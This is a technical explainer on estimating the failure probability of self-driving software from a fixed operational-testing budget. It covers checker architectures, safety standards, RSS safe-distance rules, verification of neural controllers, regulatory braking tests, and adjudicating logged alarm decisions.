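# Assessing the reliability of self-driving systems from a fixed amount of operational testing

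## What is tested and what a reliability claim says

A self-driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that drives a road vehicle in place of a person. Before the vehicle goes into service, and again whenever its software changes, an assessor has to estimate how often the system will fail. The assessor may work for the developer, a regulator or an independent laboratory, and rarely has enough evidence, because test miles are limited and people can check only a limited number of recorded decisions. Operational testing means testing in situations that match actual use. The assessor then uses statistics to turn the results into a claim about future failures.

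The approach is older than self-driving cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that established safety standards outside the car industry already include it. Those standards use it alongside other evidence, such as verification of the design and the quality of the development process. Much of that other evidence is missing for self-driving cars because of how engineers now build the software.

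### From sensors to steering

The software repeats one cycle many times a second. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a typical version, which begins with raw data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and motion sensors. Localisation software places the car on a map. Perception software combines the sensor data into a world model, usually a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each road user will go next, planning software computes a trajectory for the car, and control software converts the trajectory into steering and braking. The car moves, and the sensors record the result for the next cycle.

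Errors early in this chain affect the later steps. The planning software gets all its information about the street from the world model, so its plan doesn't account for a cyclist missing from the list. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) also describes subtler errors, such as a speed estimate that is too low or a pedestrian labeled as a cyclist.

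Developers typically train perception on data rather than write it by hand, and they increasingly train prediction and planning too. Some train a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera pixels into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports this trend among competitors of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo objects to that design but also relies heavily on learning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using one foundation model, a large network that engineers adapt to several jobs, for the driving software, the simulator that tests it and the critic that grades it. An assessor who uses evidence from such a simulator or critic is therefore relying on tools built on the same foundation model as the software under test.

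### Proposer, checker and fallback

Any one channel can be wrong, so many designs add a second to check it. The main channel proposes a trajectory, and the checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, a fallback channel takes over and brings the car to a safe state, such as a controlled stop. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) reports that an industry and academic working group compared candidate architectures for highly automated driving and found that the most suitable ones shared this pattern, called Doer/Checker/Fallback. The driver-assistance company Mobileye calls the three parts Primary, Guardian and Fallback.

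This design is attractive because the combined system can fail far less often than any one channel. Suppose each of the three channels fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The system then fails only when at least two channels fail together. This happens when the checker passes a bad proposal, or when the fallback fails after a rejection, whether or not the rejection was right. The total probability is at most about 3ε², so if each channel fails once in 1,000 uses, the system fails at most about three times in a million. Mobileye gives the same result, an error of order ε², also assuming independence. Fraunhofer acknowledges that independence is hard to achieve. For example, low sun can blind two channels that share a camera.

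Designers originally meant the checker to be the simple part. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren et al., 2018) pairs the main channel with a simpler safety supervisor. Zhao and colleagues (2020) hoped that such subsystems could avoid machine learning altogether, so that they could be verified by conventional methods. But Waymo (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that monitors every trajectory its driving software proposes, and that layer is itself AI-based, so the assessor faces the same difficulty with the checker as with the channel it checks.

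### Why reading the code settles little

To prove a program correct, an engineer needs a specification to check it against and code whose steps a person or a proof tool can follow. A conventional rule that brakes when the measured distance falls below a stated value meets both requirements. A trained perception network fails both, because its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that a reader cannot interpret individually, and nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Hoss and colleagues report the view that engineers cannot fully specify perception except by pointing to its training set, and therefore cannot fully verify it either. More powerful proof tools would not remove this obstacle, since they would still need a specification. Engineers can still prove narrower properties, for example that small changes to one image leave the output unchanged, but this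 does not establish that the car will detect the people in front of it.

### What the standards ask for

Four documents shape the safety argument for such a vehicle, and the gap just described runs through them.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Its software part (ISO, 2018) requires developers to specify safety requirements, design the software to meet them, and verify and test the result. The standard does not cover nominal performance. The 2018 second edition is still in force, but a third is being prepared. On October 14, 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the part on supporting processes.

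ISO 21448 covers cases where the system errs although nothing has broken. A working camera may still fail to pick out a pedestrian against glare, and most errors of a learned component are of this kind. ISO (2022) asks developers to show the absence of unreasonable risk from such insufficiencies in specification or performance. This first edition also remains current, as its successor was still a working draft in July 2026.

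ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) deals specifically with AI elements. It describes the properties of an AI system that a developer can use to build a safety claim, and covers wrong outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision. It added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Of the four, UL 4600 comes closest to the assessor's problem. Hoss and colleagues reviewed an early version and found that it required any claim of acceptable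 perception to include at least false negative and false positive rates, but left manufacturers some freedom in how to produce the evidence. An engineering paper from April 2026, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for the higher levels of automation and recommends UL 4600 as one complement to them.

### The running example

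Our example is an invented car whose checker contains a learned proximity alarm. A proximity alarm warns or intervenes when another road user is closer than a safe distance, for which we give formulas later. This alarm is a small neural network that takes the world model and the proposed trajectory as input and outputs either "alarm" or "no alarm". The developers have frozen the software for the assessment. The assessor can afford to check at most 100,000 of the alarm's decisions.

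A decision is one occasion on which the component must give an answer. Salako and Muhammad likewise count each run of a monitor that allows or blocks a proposed action as one decision, however many camera images or lidar samples went into it. A failure is a wrong answer. It is a false alarm if the component raises an alarm when the rule, applied to the true situation, does not call for one, and a missed alarm if the component raises none when the rule does. For a whole vehicle, "failure" may instead mean a crash, a near miss or a disengagement, in which a human driver takes over during testing. The 100,000 checked decisions are the testing budget, the fixed amount of evidence available. For other assessments, the budget might be a number of miles or of scenarios, which are short episodes of traffic such as a car cutting in.

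Two further terms, often confused, describe where the alarm works. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the developers designed the system for, here dry city streets in daylight at up to 30 miles per hour. The operational profile is a probability distribution over the situations the system will meet in use, so it includes how often each one occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses the profile to define the failure probability as the sum of the operational frequencies of all the scenarios in which the system fails. The same sum can be used for decisions instead of scenarios.

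A failure probability therefore depends on driving conditions as well as on the software. Suppose the alarm fails when, and only when, low sun shines straight into the camera. In the city where the assessor tests, this happens on 1 in 20,000 decisions, so the failure probability is 1 in 20,000. In a second city, with long avenues running east to west, it happens on 1 in 2,000 decisions. The failure probability there is ten times higher, even though the software is identical and both cities lie inside the operational design domain.

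### The five parts of a claim

A complete claim about the alarm would be: "On dry city streets in daylight at up to 30 miles per hour, with traffic like that of the test city and the present software, the probability of a wrong answer is below 1 in 10,000 per decision, with 95% classical confidence." It specifies an event (a wrong answer), a unit of exposure (the decision), a bound (1 in 10,000), a confidence level and the conditions of use. If any of these is missing, the claim is no longer useful, sometimes for reasons that are easy to miss.

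The event matters because a single error rate can hide the dangerous errors. Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 calls for an alarm. An alarm that never sounds is wrong on only 1 decision in 1,000, so it is 99.9% accurate even though it misses every danger. An alarm that misses a tenth of the dangers and never sounds falsely is wrong on 1 decision in 10,000. These error rates are fractions of all decisions, including the safe ones. Salako and Muhammad define their two error probabilities the same way, so those probabilities also differ from the share of dangers missed.

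Changing the unit can make just as much difference to how reliable the alarm seems. If the alarm runs ten times a second at a steady 30 miles per hour, it makes 1,200 decisions per mile. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per decision then means one wrong answer about every eight miles on average. In the 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues list miles, trips, scenarios and single demands as possible units, and base the choice on whether the statistical model is believable at that scale.

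A report of "no failures seen" contains neither the bound nor the confidence level. It would be equally true whether the system had made 100 decisions or 100,000.

### Independent trials

In the simplest model, every decision fails with the same unknown probability p, regardless of whether the others fail. The chance of no failures in n decisions is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of exactly k failures is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k failures among n decisions.

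The number of failures in a test can vary considerably by chance, even when the software is the same. If the alarm's true failure probability were 1 in 100,000, a test of 100,000 decisions would end with no failures about 37% of the time, exactly one failure another 37%, and two or more the remaining 26%. The observed failure rate should therefore not be taken as the true failure probability.

The model assumes that p stays constant, which requires frozen software and a stable operational profile, and that once p is known, the outcome of one decision gives no information about the next. Real driving easily breaks this independence assumption, because ten decisions made in one second can all concern the same cyclist in the same light. Salako and Muhammad call the assumption approximate at best, while Zhao and colleagues, in 2020, considered the model an acceptable approximation in many practical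 cases. The assumption's plausibility depends largely on how the assessor picks the decisions. Picking 100,000 at random from months of driving comes much closer to independence than taking 100,000 in a row, which would cover less than three hours at ten per second.

### Two meanings of 95% confidence

Suppose a preliminary test of 300 decisions produces no failures, and the claim is that the alarm's failure probability is below 1 in 100. An alarm with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 100 would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing no failures in the test, and a worse alarm would have a smaller chance. The assessor can therefore state the bound with 95% classical confidence, meaning that an alarm worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

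The probability that an alarm that passes the test meets the bound depends on how common good alarms are among those tested, so the claim does not mean that the alarm is 95% likely to meet it. Suppose 1,000 alarms from different developers take the 300-decision test. Of these, 100 are good and fail once in 1,000 decisions, while 900 are poor and fail once in 100. About 74 good alarms and 44 poor ones pass without a failure, so only 63% of those that pass are good. If 900 were good and 100 were poor, about 667 good alarms and 5 poor ones would pass, so 99% of those that passed would be good.

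Those percentages are posterior confidence, which is the probability that the failure probability is below the bound, given stated prior beliefs and the test results. The classical figure was 95% for both groups of alarms because it describes only how hard the test is to pass. Zhao and colleagues write that the two notions have "radically different meanings", although people call both "confidence" and base decisions on either.

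Posterior confidence is what a regulator or a passenger would want to know, but calculating it requires a prior. No assessor has a warehouse of 1,000 comparable alarms to count, so the prior has to come from other evidence, such as results on similar systems or the development team's record. When a test produces few or no failures, the posterior confidence depends heavily on the prior, as the difference between 63% and 99% shows. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues and Salako and Muhammad develop, reduces this dependence by using only the prior beliefs an assessor can justify and reporting the worst result consistent with them.

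## Turning a proximity rule into a testable alarm

To identify false and missed alarms, an assessor needs a rule that determines, for every traffic situation, whether there should be an alarm. "Closer than a safe distance" is not enough because it doesn't specify the distance. The rule must be a formula that takes measurable quantities, such as the gap between two cars and their speeds, and returns yes or no.

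### Three rules for "too close"

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever the gap falls below a fixed distance, say 10 m. This rule is flawed because it ignores speed, as Hasuo (2022) points out in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. Ten metres is plenty in a slow queue, but a car at 20 m/s (45 mph) covers it in half a second.

Time to collision is a more common measure. It divides the gap by the closing speed, so a car doing 20 m/s that is 40 m behind a car doing 15 m/s has 8 seconds left. A rule might call for an alarm below 3 seconds. But the calculation assumes that both cars hold their present speeds. Two cars at 20 m/s, 5 m apart, have an infinite time to collision, so no threshold would trigger an alarm. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car responds half a second later at 4 m/s², they collide about 1.2 seconds after the front car starts braking.

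Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes that sudden braking into account. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, 2017) defines a following distance as safe if the rear car could stop in time even when the front car brakes hard without warning and the rear car reacts late. The table applies all three rules to four situations, with the RSS distance in brackets.

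| Situation | Fixed distance (10 m) | Time to collision (3 s) | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars at 2 m/s, 6 m apart | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm (2.1 m) |
| Both cars at 20 m/s, 15 m apart | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm (40.4 m) |
| Rear car 20 m/s, front car 15 m/s, 40 m apart | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm (51.3 m) |
| Rear car 10 m/s, front car standing, 18 m apart | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm (20.4 m) |

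The rules give different results in every row, so an alarm that is perfect under one rule would often fail under another. A failure probability is therefore meaningful only if the assessor states which rule was used.

### Deriving the safe following distance

Suppose the front car starts braking as hard as it can. The rear car, travelling at speed v_r, has a response time ρ before its own brakes take effect. In the worst case, it accelerates at the maximum rate a_max throughout that time, covering a distance of v_r × ρ + ½ × a_max × ρ² and reaching a speed of v_r + a_max × ρ.

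Next the rear car brakes at a rate of at least b_rear. A car that slows at a constant rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). The rear car's braking distance is therefore at most (v_r + a_max × ρ)²/(2 × b_rear).

The front car also moves forward while it stops. If it brakes at no more than b_front, it travels at least v_f²/(2 × b_front), which the rear car can subtract from the gap it needs. The safe distance is

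d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_max × ρ² + (v_r + a_max × ρ)²/(2 × b_rear) − v_f²/(2 × b_front),

or zero if this comes out negative.

For example, suppose a rear car is travelling at 20 m/s behind a front car at 15 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m during the response time and reaches 21 m/s, then needs 21²/8 = 55.13 m to stop. The front car travels 15²/16 = 14.06 m before stopping. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.13 − 14.06, or about 51.3 m. At the city speeds of the running example, it is much shorter, about 22 m with both cars at 30 mph and the other values unchanged.

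The derivation compares only where the cars stop, although they could touch earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore comes either at the start or at the end. Hasuo calls this assumption crucial. For example, suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s and the front car at 4 m/s² from 12 m/s, with no response delay. The formula gives a safe distance of 25 − 18 = 7 m, but the rear car gains 8 m on the front car before their speeds match, so cars that start 7 m apart collide. This could matter in practice, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher braking rate for robotic cars, and developers who raise it above the front car's rate need a different formula.

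### A few metres of perception error

The alarm relies on the gap in the world model, not the true gap. In the worked example, the threshold is 51.3 m. Suppose the true gap is 50 m, so the rule requires an alarm, but the perception software places the front car 3 m too far away. The alarm receives a gap of 53 m and stays silent, which is a missed alarm. If the true gap is 53 m and the software places the front car 3 m too close, the alarm sounds at an apparent 50 m, which is a false alarm. Both count as failures even though the alarm's logic was correct, because failure is defined by the true situation.

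Speed errors change the safe distance that the software computes. If it overestimates the front car's speed by 3 m/s, that distance drops from 51.3 to 45.1 m, and the alarm stays silent at a true gap of 48 m even though the measured gap is exact. An error of 1 m/s in the rear car's speed changes the computed safe distance by nearly 6 m.

The number of failures depends on how often traffic comes near the line. Suppose the error in the gap is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to +3 m. Only true gaps within 3 m of the line can then give a wrong answer, and if gaps are spread evenly over that band, a quarter of the decisions inside it are wrong. If 2% of all decisions fall in the band, the failure probability is 0.5%, or about 500 wrong answers in the budget of 100,000. That is far above the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000, and most of the errors would occur when the true gap is within a metre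 or two of the line.

One remedy is to state a tolerance in advance, for example that either answer is acceptable within 3 m of the line, and to count only the errors outside it. The claim should include the tolerance, because an assessor who widened it after seeing the results could reclassify failures as acceptable. Developers can also set the alarm's threshold high enough that every error is a false alarm. If the gap error never exceeds 3 m, an alarm that sounds at every measured gap below 54.3 m will catch every true gap below the line, but it will sometimes sound at true gaps of up to 57.3 m.

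### Why a car that obeys the rule never hits the car in front

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is below the safe distance, and they define the "proper response" it requires. During the response time, which starts when the situation becomes dangerous, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a_max. After that it must brake at b_rear or harder until the gap is safe again. A car standing still in a dangerous situation must not set off.

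The proof that this prevents every rear-end collision, however long the trip, works by induction. The car starts in a safe moment because it may set off only when the gap is safe. If the situation never becomes dangerous after a safe moment, no collision can follow, because the gap has to pass through the dangerous range before it reaches zero. If it does become dangerous, the car makes the proper response, and the formula guarantees enough room to stop even in the worst case. Either the gap becomes safe again before the rear car stops, or the rear car stops without contact and waits until it does. Both outcomes bring the car to a new safe moment, and the same argument applies from there.

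Hasuo describes the benefit as reducing future safety to a condition that someone can check in the present. An assessor can therefore grade a decision from a single instant, without waiting to see whether a crash follows.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) confirmed the result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They also proved that this is the smallest safe distance. If the cars start any closer, some permitted sequence of accelerating and braking ends in a collision.

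All of this depends on assumptions about the road. The front car must not brake harder than b_front or roll backwards. The rear car must respond within ρ, including sensor and software delays, and must achieve b_rear with its own tyres on whatever surface it is driving on. The measured gap and speeds must be right. Strauss and Mitsch did not model tyre friction and left sideways movement to later research. Because of the proof, an assessor does not have to test the arithmetic, but still has to estimate how often the assumptions fail in traffic.

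### Choosing the parameters

The safe distance varies considerably with its inputs. The table starts from the worked example and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 51.3 m |
| Response time 0.3 s | 45.1 m |
| Response time 1 s | 67.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 32.9 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Cautious values cover more of what other drivers might do, but they make the car brake unnecessarily. In steady traffic at 20 m/s, the example values require a gap of 40.4 m, or about two seconds. If developers assume that the front car could stop instantly, the required gap rises to 65.4 m. Other drivers would pull into a gap that long, and the car would have to brake again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this extreme setting does not allow a normal flow of traffic. A more optimistic assumption, that the self-driving car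 will brake at 6 m/s², cuts the gap to 32.9 m, but the proof then fails for any car that can't brake that hard on a wet road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values, since these define what each driver may assume about the others. They would allow different values for robotic cars and for rain, snow and ice. Hasuo quotes values from a calibration study that match the worked example except for a shorter response time of 0.3 s.

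Even that small difference can change a test result. In the worked example, with a true gap of 48 m, raising no alarm counts as a missed alarm if the response time is 0.5 s but is correct if it is 0.3 s. The assessor should therefore fix the parameters, the rule and the tolerance before the test and include them in the claim.

### Objections to the rule

The most practical complaint is that each formula covers only one scenario. The one above covers a car following another in a single lane, but a proximity alarm in a city must also handle cyclists, junctions and oncoming traffic, which need their own derivations. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, the safe distance must let both of them stop. If each is doing 10 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged, that distance is about 41 m. Hasuo concedes that the number of scenarios is huge, but replies that an incomplete set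 of rules still protects the car in the scenarios it covers, and that a proved rule stays proved. This is a good reason to put such rules in a car, but it helps the assessor less. For decisions that no rule covers, the assessor has no agreed right answer and must either write one or exclude those decisions from the claim.

Critics also find the rules too conservative because they address only safety. Hasuo accepts this and points to work on more permissive versions. One lets the car swerve as well as brake, which reduces the distance it needs.

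Perception errors are a more serious problem, because the proof depends on the measured gap and speeds being correct. Researchers have proposed rules that tolerate errors of a limited size, and Hasuo also mentions using a network's confidence scores and checking for disagreement between sensors. These remedies help only if someone knows how large the errors are and how often they exceed the limit, which again requires data. Mobileye's own answer concerns the whole vehicle and combines redundant sensing with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

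The rule also cannot prevent every crash. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane cannot avoid being hit if they close in on it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise only that a car following the rules will never cause an accident. That may be enough for a court deciding liability, but a crash count for the whole vehicle includes crashes that other drivers caused.

A modern driving system contains so much machine learning that nobody can prove it obeys the rule. The usual solution is to leave the learned controller unproved and add a simple monitor, which checks the safe distance and switches to a simple braking routine when the gap gets too small, much like the Doer/Checker/Fallback pattern. The proof then has to cover only the monitor and the braking routine. Our invented car can't use this argument yet, because its checker is a neural network. Where a formula exists, its developers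 could run that instead of the network. Otherwise they would have to check the network against the rule, which is possible for small networks.

### Checking a learned controller against the rule

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) did this for a simulated car on a single-lane highway. A neural network chose between braking, accelerating and holding speed. They first proved a rule, much like the RSS distance, that determines which actions are safe in each state. They then used a verification tool to search the network's whole input space for states where it would choose an unsafe action.

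The search took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 counterexample regions, which are patches of the input space where the network breaks the rule. The researchers ran simulations from representative points in these regions. With the simulator's normal traffic, they found 538 crashes, all of which braking would have avoided. When they made the front car brake hard, they found 3,593 crashes. They attribute the failures to the network's training, which included few examples of the situation the rule is meant for because cars in the simulator rarely braked hard.

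The search doesn't measure how often a car would enter any of these regions, so the figure of 14,917 is neither a failure count nor a basis for estimating a failure probability.

The researchers then tried two safeguards: a monitor that replaced any unsafe choice with a fallback action, and a shield that picked the network's highest-ranked action among those that passed the check. They ran 1,000 simulations with a hard-braking front car, all from states in which the rear car could still avoid a crash. The network crashed in 99.6% of them on its own and in none with either safeguard. Strauss and Mitsch had seen the same effect in a single simulated case, where their monitor flagged a faulty controller that kept accelerating at a moment when braking would have prevented the collision.

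Retraining also seemed to work at first. Prebet and colleagues trained a smaller network in traffic where cars often braked hard, and it had no crashes in 1,000 simulations. But the verification tool found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from these produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic. (This region count isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the second search covered up to five cars and the first only two.) A thousand simulations without a crash support an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the crash probability, with 95% classical confidence, for starting states drawn in the same way. The tool searched for states that such a draw rarely or never produces, so the two results don't conflict.

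The study also shows how easily a proof and a simulator can differ in their assumptions about how a car behaves. In the simulator's original configuration, the "brake" command lowered the target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s when told to brake. The proof did not apply until the researchers trained a new network with real braking. They later found 221 crashes in which the car braked fully and still collided, which the proof had ruled out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these crashes, and they disappeared with finer steps. An assessor should check for both kinds of mismatch before grading an alarm in simulation, or some of the recorded failures will come from the simulator.

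### How regulators test collision alarms

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 covers forward-collision warning, which alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the driver doesn't. It applies to cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, as in force in August 2026, requires both functions to work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians.

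The tests for missed activations take place on a track, where a car approaches a dummy vehicle that is standing still, moving at a steady 20 km/h or braking. The car passes the test if it gives a warning, brakes and makes no contact. In some runs a test driver also brakes, one second after the warning. Test speeds go up to 100 km/h, so no track test covers speeds from there to 145 km/h. The standard uses time to collision only to set up the approach to a standing or slower vehicle. The controlled part of the run begins 5 seconds from impact, which is 111 m away for a car travelling at 80 km/h towards a standing vehicle.

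The standard contains no safe distance like the one in RSS. Under RSS, with the parameters of the worked example, a car approaching a standing vehicle at 80 km/h would need to raise an alarm at 79 m. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only 31 m to stop, so it could start braking much later and still pass the standard's test. Under RSS, that delay would count as a long series of missed alarms, so an assessor can't treat a pass on the track as evidence about an alarm built to a different rule.

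The equipment maker 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* describes two tests for false activations. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles outside its path. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. A needless warning without braking doesn't fail the car, although it would be a false alarm in our example.

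These tests give very little information about failure probabilities. The equipment maker VBOX Automotive's *FMVSS 127 Whitepaper* describes the requirement as a 100% pass rate on single runs, but a car that fails one run in ten, independently each time, still has a 12% chance of passing twenty in a row. The test conditions are also favourable. The track must be dry, with no rain or fog, and eCFR rules out daylight runs towards or away from a low sun, so the tests would never reveal a fault that occurs only when low sun shines into the alarm's camera.

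Manufacturers do not yet have to meet the standard. Congress ordered such a rule in a 2021 infrastructure law, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2024). NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, issued the rule in May 2024. Carmakers sued in January 2025. The court paused the case the following month at the government's request, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026). Manufacturers must comply by September 1, 2029, though small manufacturers have an extra year.

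On November 24, 2026, the regulator proposed to move both dates back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The proposal is open for comment, and the 2029 date stands until the regulator adopts it, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the change is final. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The regulator argues that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It has also asked for data on how often these systems brake for no reason, which two staged situations on a dry track cannot reveal.

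## Recording alarm decisions and judging which were wrong

Measuring how often an alarm is wrong in real traffic requires recorded driving. For each decision, the assessor needs a record of what the alarm did and a judgement of what it should have done. Adjudication means making that judgement after the event, independently of the alarm.

### What to log

Salako and Muhammad describe an ideal log that records every decision with the software version, the inputs a reviewer will need later, and tags for the driving conditions. The tags let the assessor select the decisions made under the conditions the claim covers.

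A reviewer can't reliably judge our invented alarm from the alarm's own inputs alone. If the world model places a car 3 m too far away, a reviewer who reads the gap from the world model repeats the error and marks a missed alarm as correct. The log therefore also needs the raw camera and lidar data or, better, measurements from separate sensors. Hoss and colleagues describe the second option, a reference system that observes the same scene as the system under test.

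A log of only the moments when the alarm sounded would contain every false alarm but no missed alarms. Developers may be tempted to keep such a log because storage is expensive.

Continuous logging is feasible, at least for a small fleet. In the US Safety Pilot, a field trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, cars broadcast their positions and speeds to each other by radio and warned their drivers of possible collisions. Nodine, Stevens and colleagues (2015) evaluated the warnings in *Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*. In the main group, 127 people each drove a specially built car for about six months. The cars recorded video from six cameras and stored other data ten times a second, which produced 792 million data records over 22,000 hours.

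### Judging a decision by what happened next

Once the assessor has fixed the rule, its parameters and the tolerance, a reviewer applies them to each logged decision. The reviewer should not see the alarm's output or internal score, because someone who knows that an alarm sounded will look for a reason. The assessor then compares the reviewer's answers with the alarm's decisions and counts false and missed alarms separately, partly because the split can change which claim the results support.

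In the Safety Pilot, analysts watched the video from ten seconds before each alert to five seconds after it. They called a forward-collision alert valid if any part of the vehicle that triggered it was ahead in the driver's own lane and not pulling away. Only 33% of 1,115 alerts met this test, which was lenient because an alert could pass even if no crash was close. The share of valid alerts for which drivers braked or steered within five seconds ranged from 33% to 79%, depending on the manufacturer.

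The records don't mark missed alerts, so Nodine and colleagues searched for moments like those in which alerts had sounded. For forward collisions, they looked mainly for cars that braked harder than 0.4 g behind another equipped vehicle, less than three seconds from impact, without an alert. They found nine candidates. In eight, the driver had braked before an alert was due. In the ninth, the car was in neutral, which switched off the prototype's alerts. They therefore reported no missed forward-collision alerts.

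That zero is weak evidence. They called the search exploratory, and without the manufacturers' confidential warning logic they could neither confirm nor rule out a miss. Their filter also skipped any case where the driver braked gently or not at all. A random sample of moments without a warning would have taken more work but would have allowed an estimate of the miss rate.

In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) also labelled moments without an alarm. They tested a monitor that warns when other road users turn out to be more dangerous to the car than the software had predicted. They labelled 2,568 short stretches of driving by hand, comparing plots of the predicted paths with the paths that road users then took. The labeller did not use the planning costs or likelihoods on which the competing monitors relied,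 so the monitors could not influence the labels used to grade them.

A reviewer's sense of danger can differ from the formal rule. Farid and colleagues set one version of the monitor so that, in theory, it would miss at most 5% of anomalies, defined as outcomes among the worst 5% of those predicted. Against the hand labels, it missed 13.9%. They attribute this largely to the labeller, who also counted milder surprises as anomalies. The setting that best matched the labels corresponded to roughly the worst 35%. An assessor who wants to test a stated rule should therefore have reviewers measure the gap and speeds and apply the formula, rather than ask them whether the scene looks dangerous.

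### When the alarm makes the car brake

Suppose the alarm sounds, the car brakes and no crash follows. The braking may have prevented a crash, or it may have been unnecessary. We can't tell which from the recording, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the alarm.

RSS avoids part of the problem because it uses the gap and speeds at the moment of the decision, which later braking can't change. But other rules may depend on whether the proposed trajectory would bring the car too close over the next few seconds, and if the car brakes, the record doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Developers can run the alarm silently, with its output disconnected from the brakes. Even then, a human driver may brake at the same moment and remove the danger.

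In simulation, an assessor can observe what happens both with and without a safety monitor. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Terrosi and colleagues, who recorded runs of a simulated controller and then replayed them with a monitor switched on. On a public road, the assessor can observe only one of these outcomes and has to reconstruct the other, which is called counterfactual simulation.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all in 2019. Trained operators sat behind the wheel and sometimes took over, so the missing future was the one in which the software kept driving. The reconstruction had three steps:

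1. They gave the driving software the car's recorded motion and sensor data from the takeover, and simulated where it would have driven. They used the software version that was on the car at the time, because later versions had benefited from lessons learned in these same events.
2. They checked whether the simulated car overlapped at any moment with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. Where it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded path with the output of a behaviour model, which brakes or swerves after a realistic response time.

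The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. In the paper's example, the software slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never needs to brake. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the recorded path of the car behind runs straight through it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

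More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. Of the 47 contacts counted, 18 actually happened and 29 were simulated, so most of the count depends on models. In one simulated case, a car was driving the wrong way at night. The researchers assumed that its driver was impaired and would not react, and the simulation ended in a 29 mph impact, though an alert driver might have swerved.

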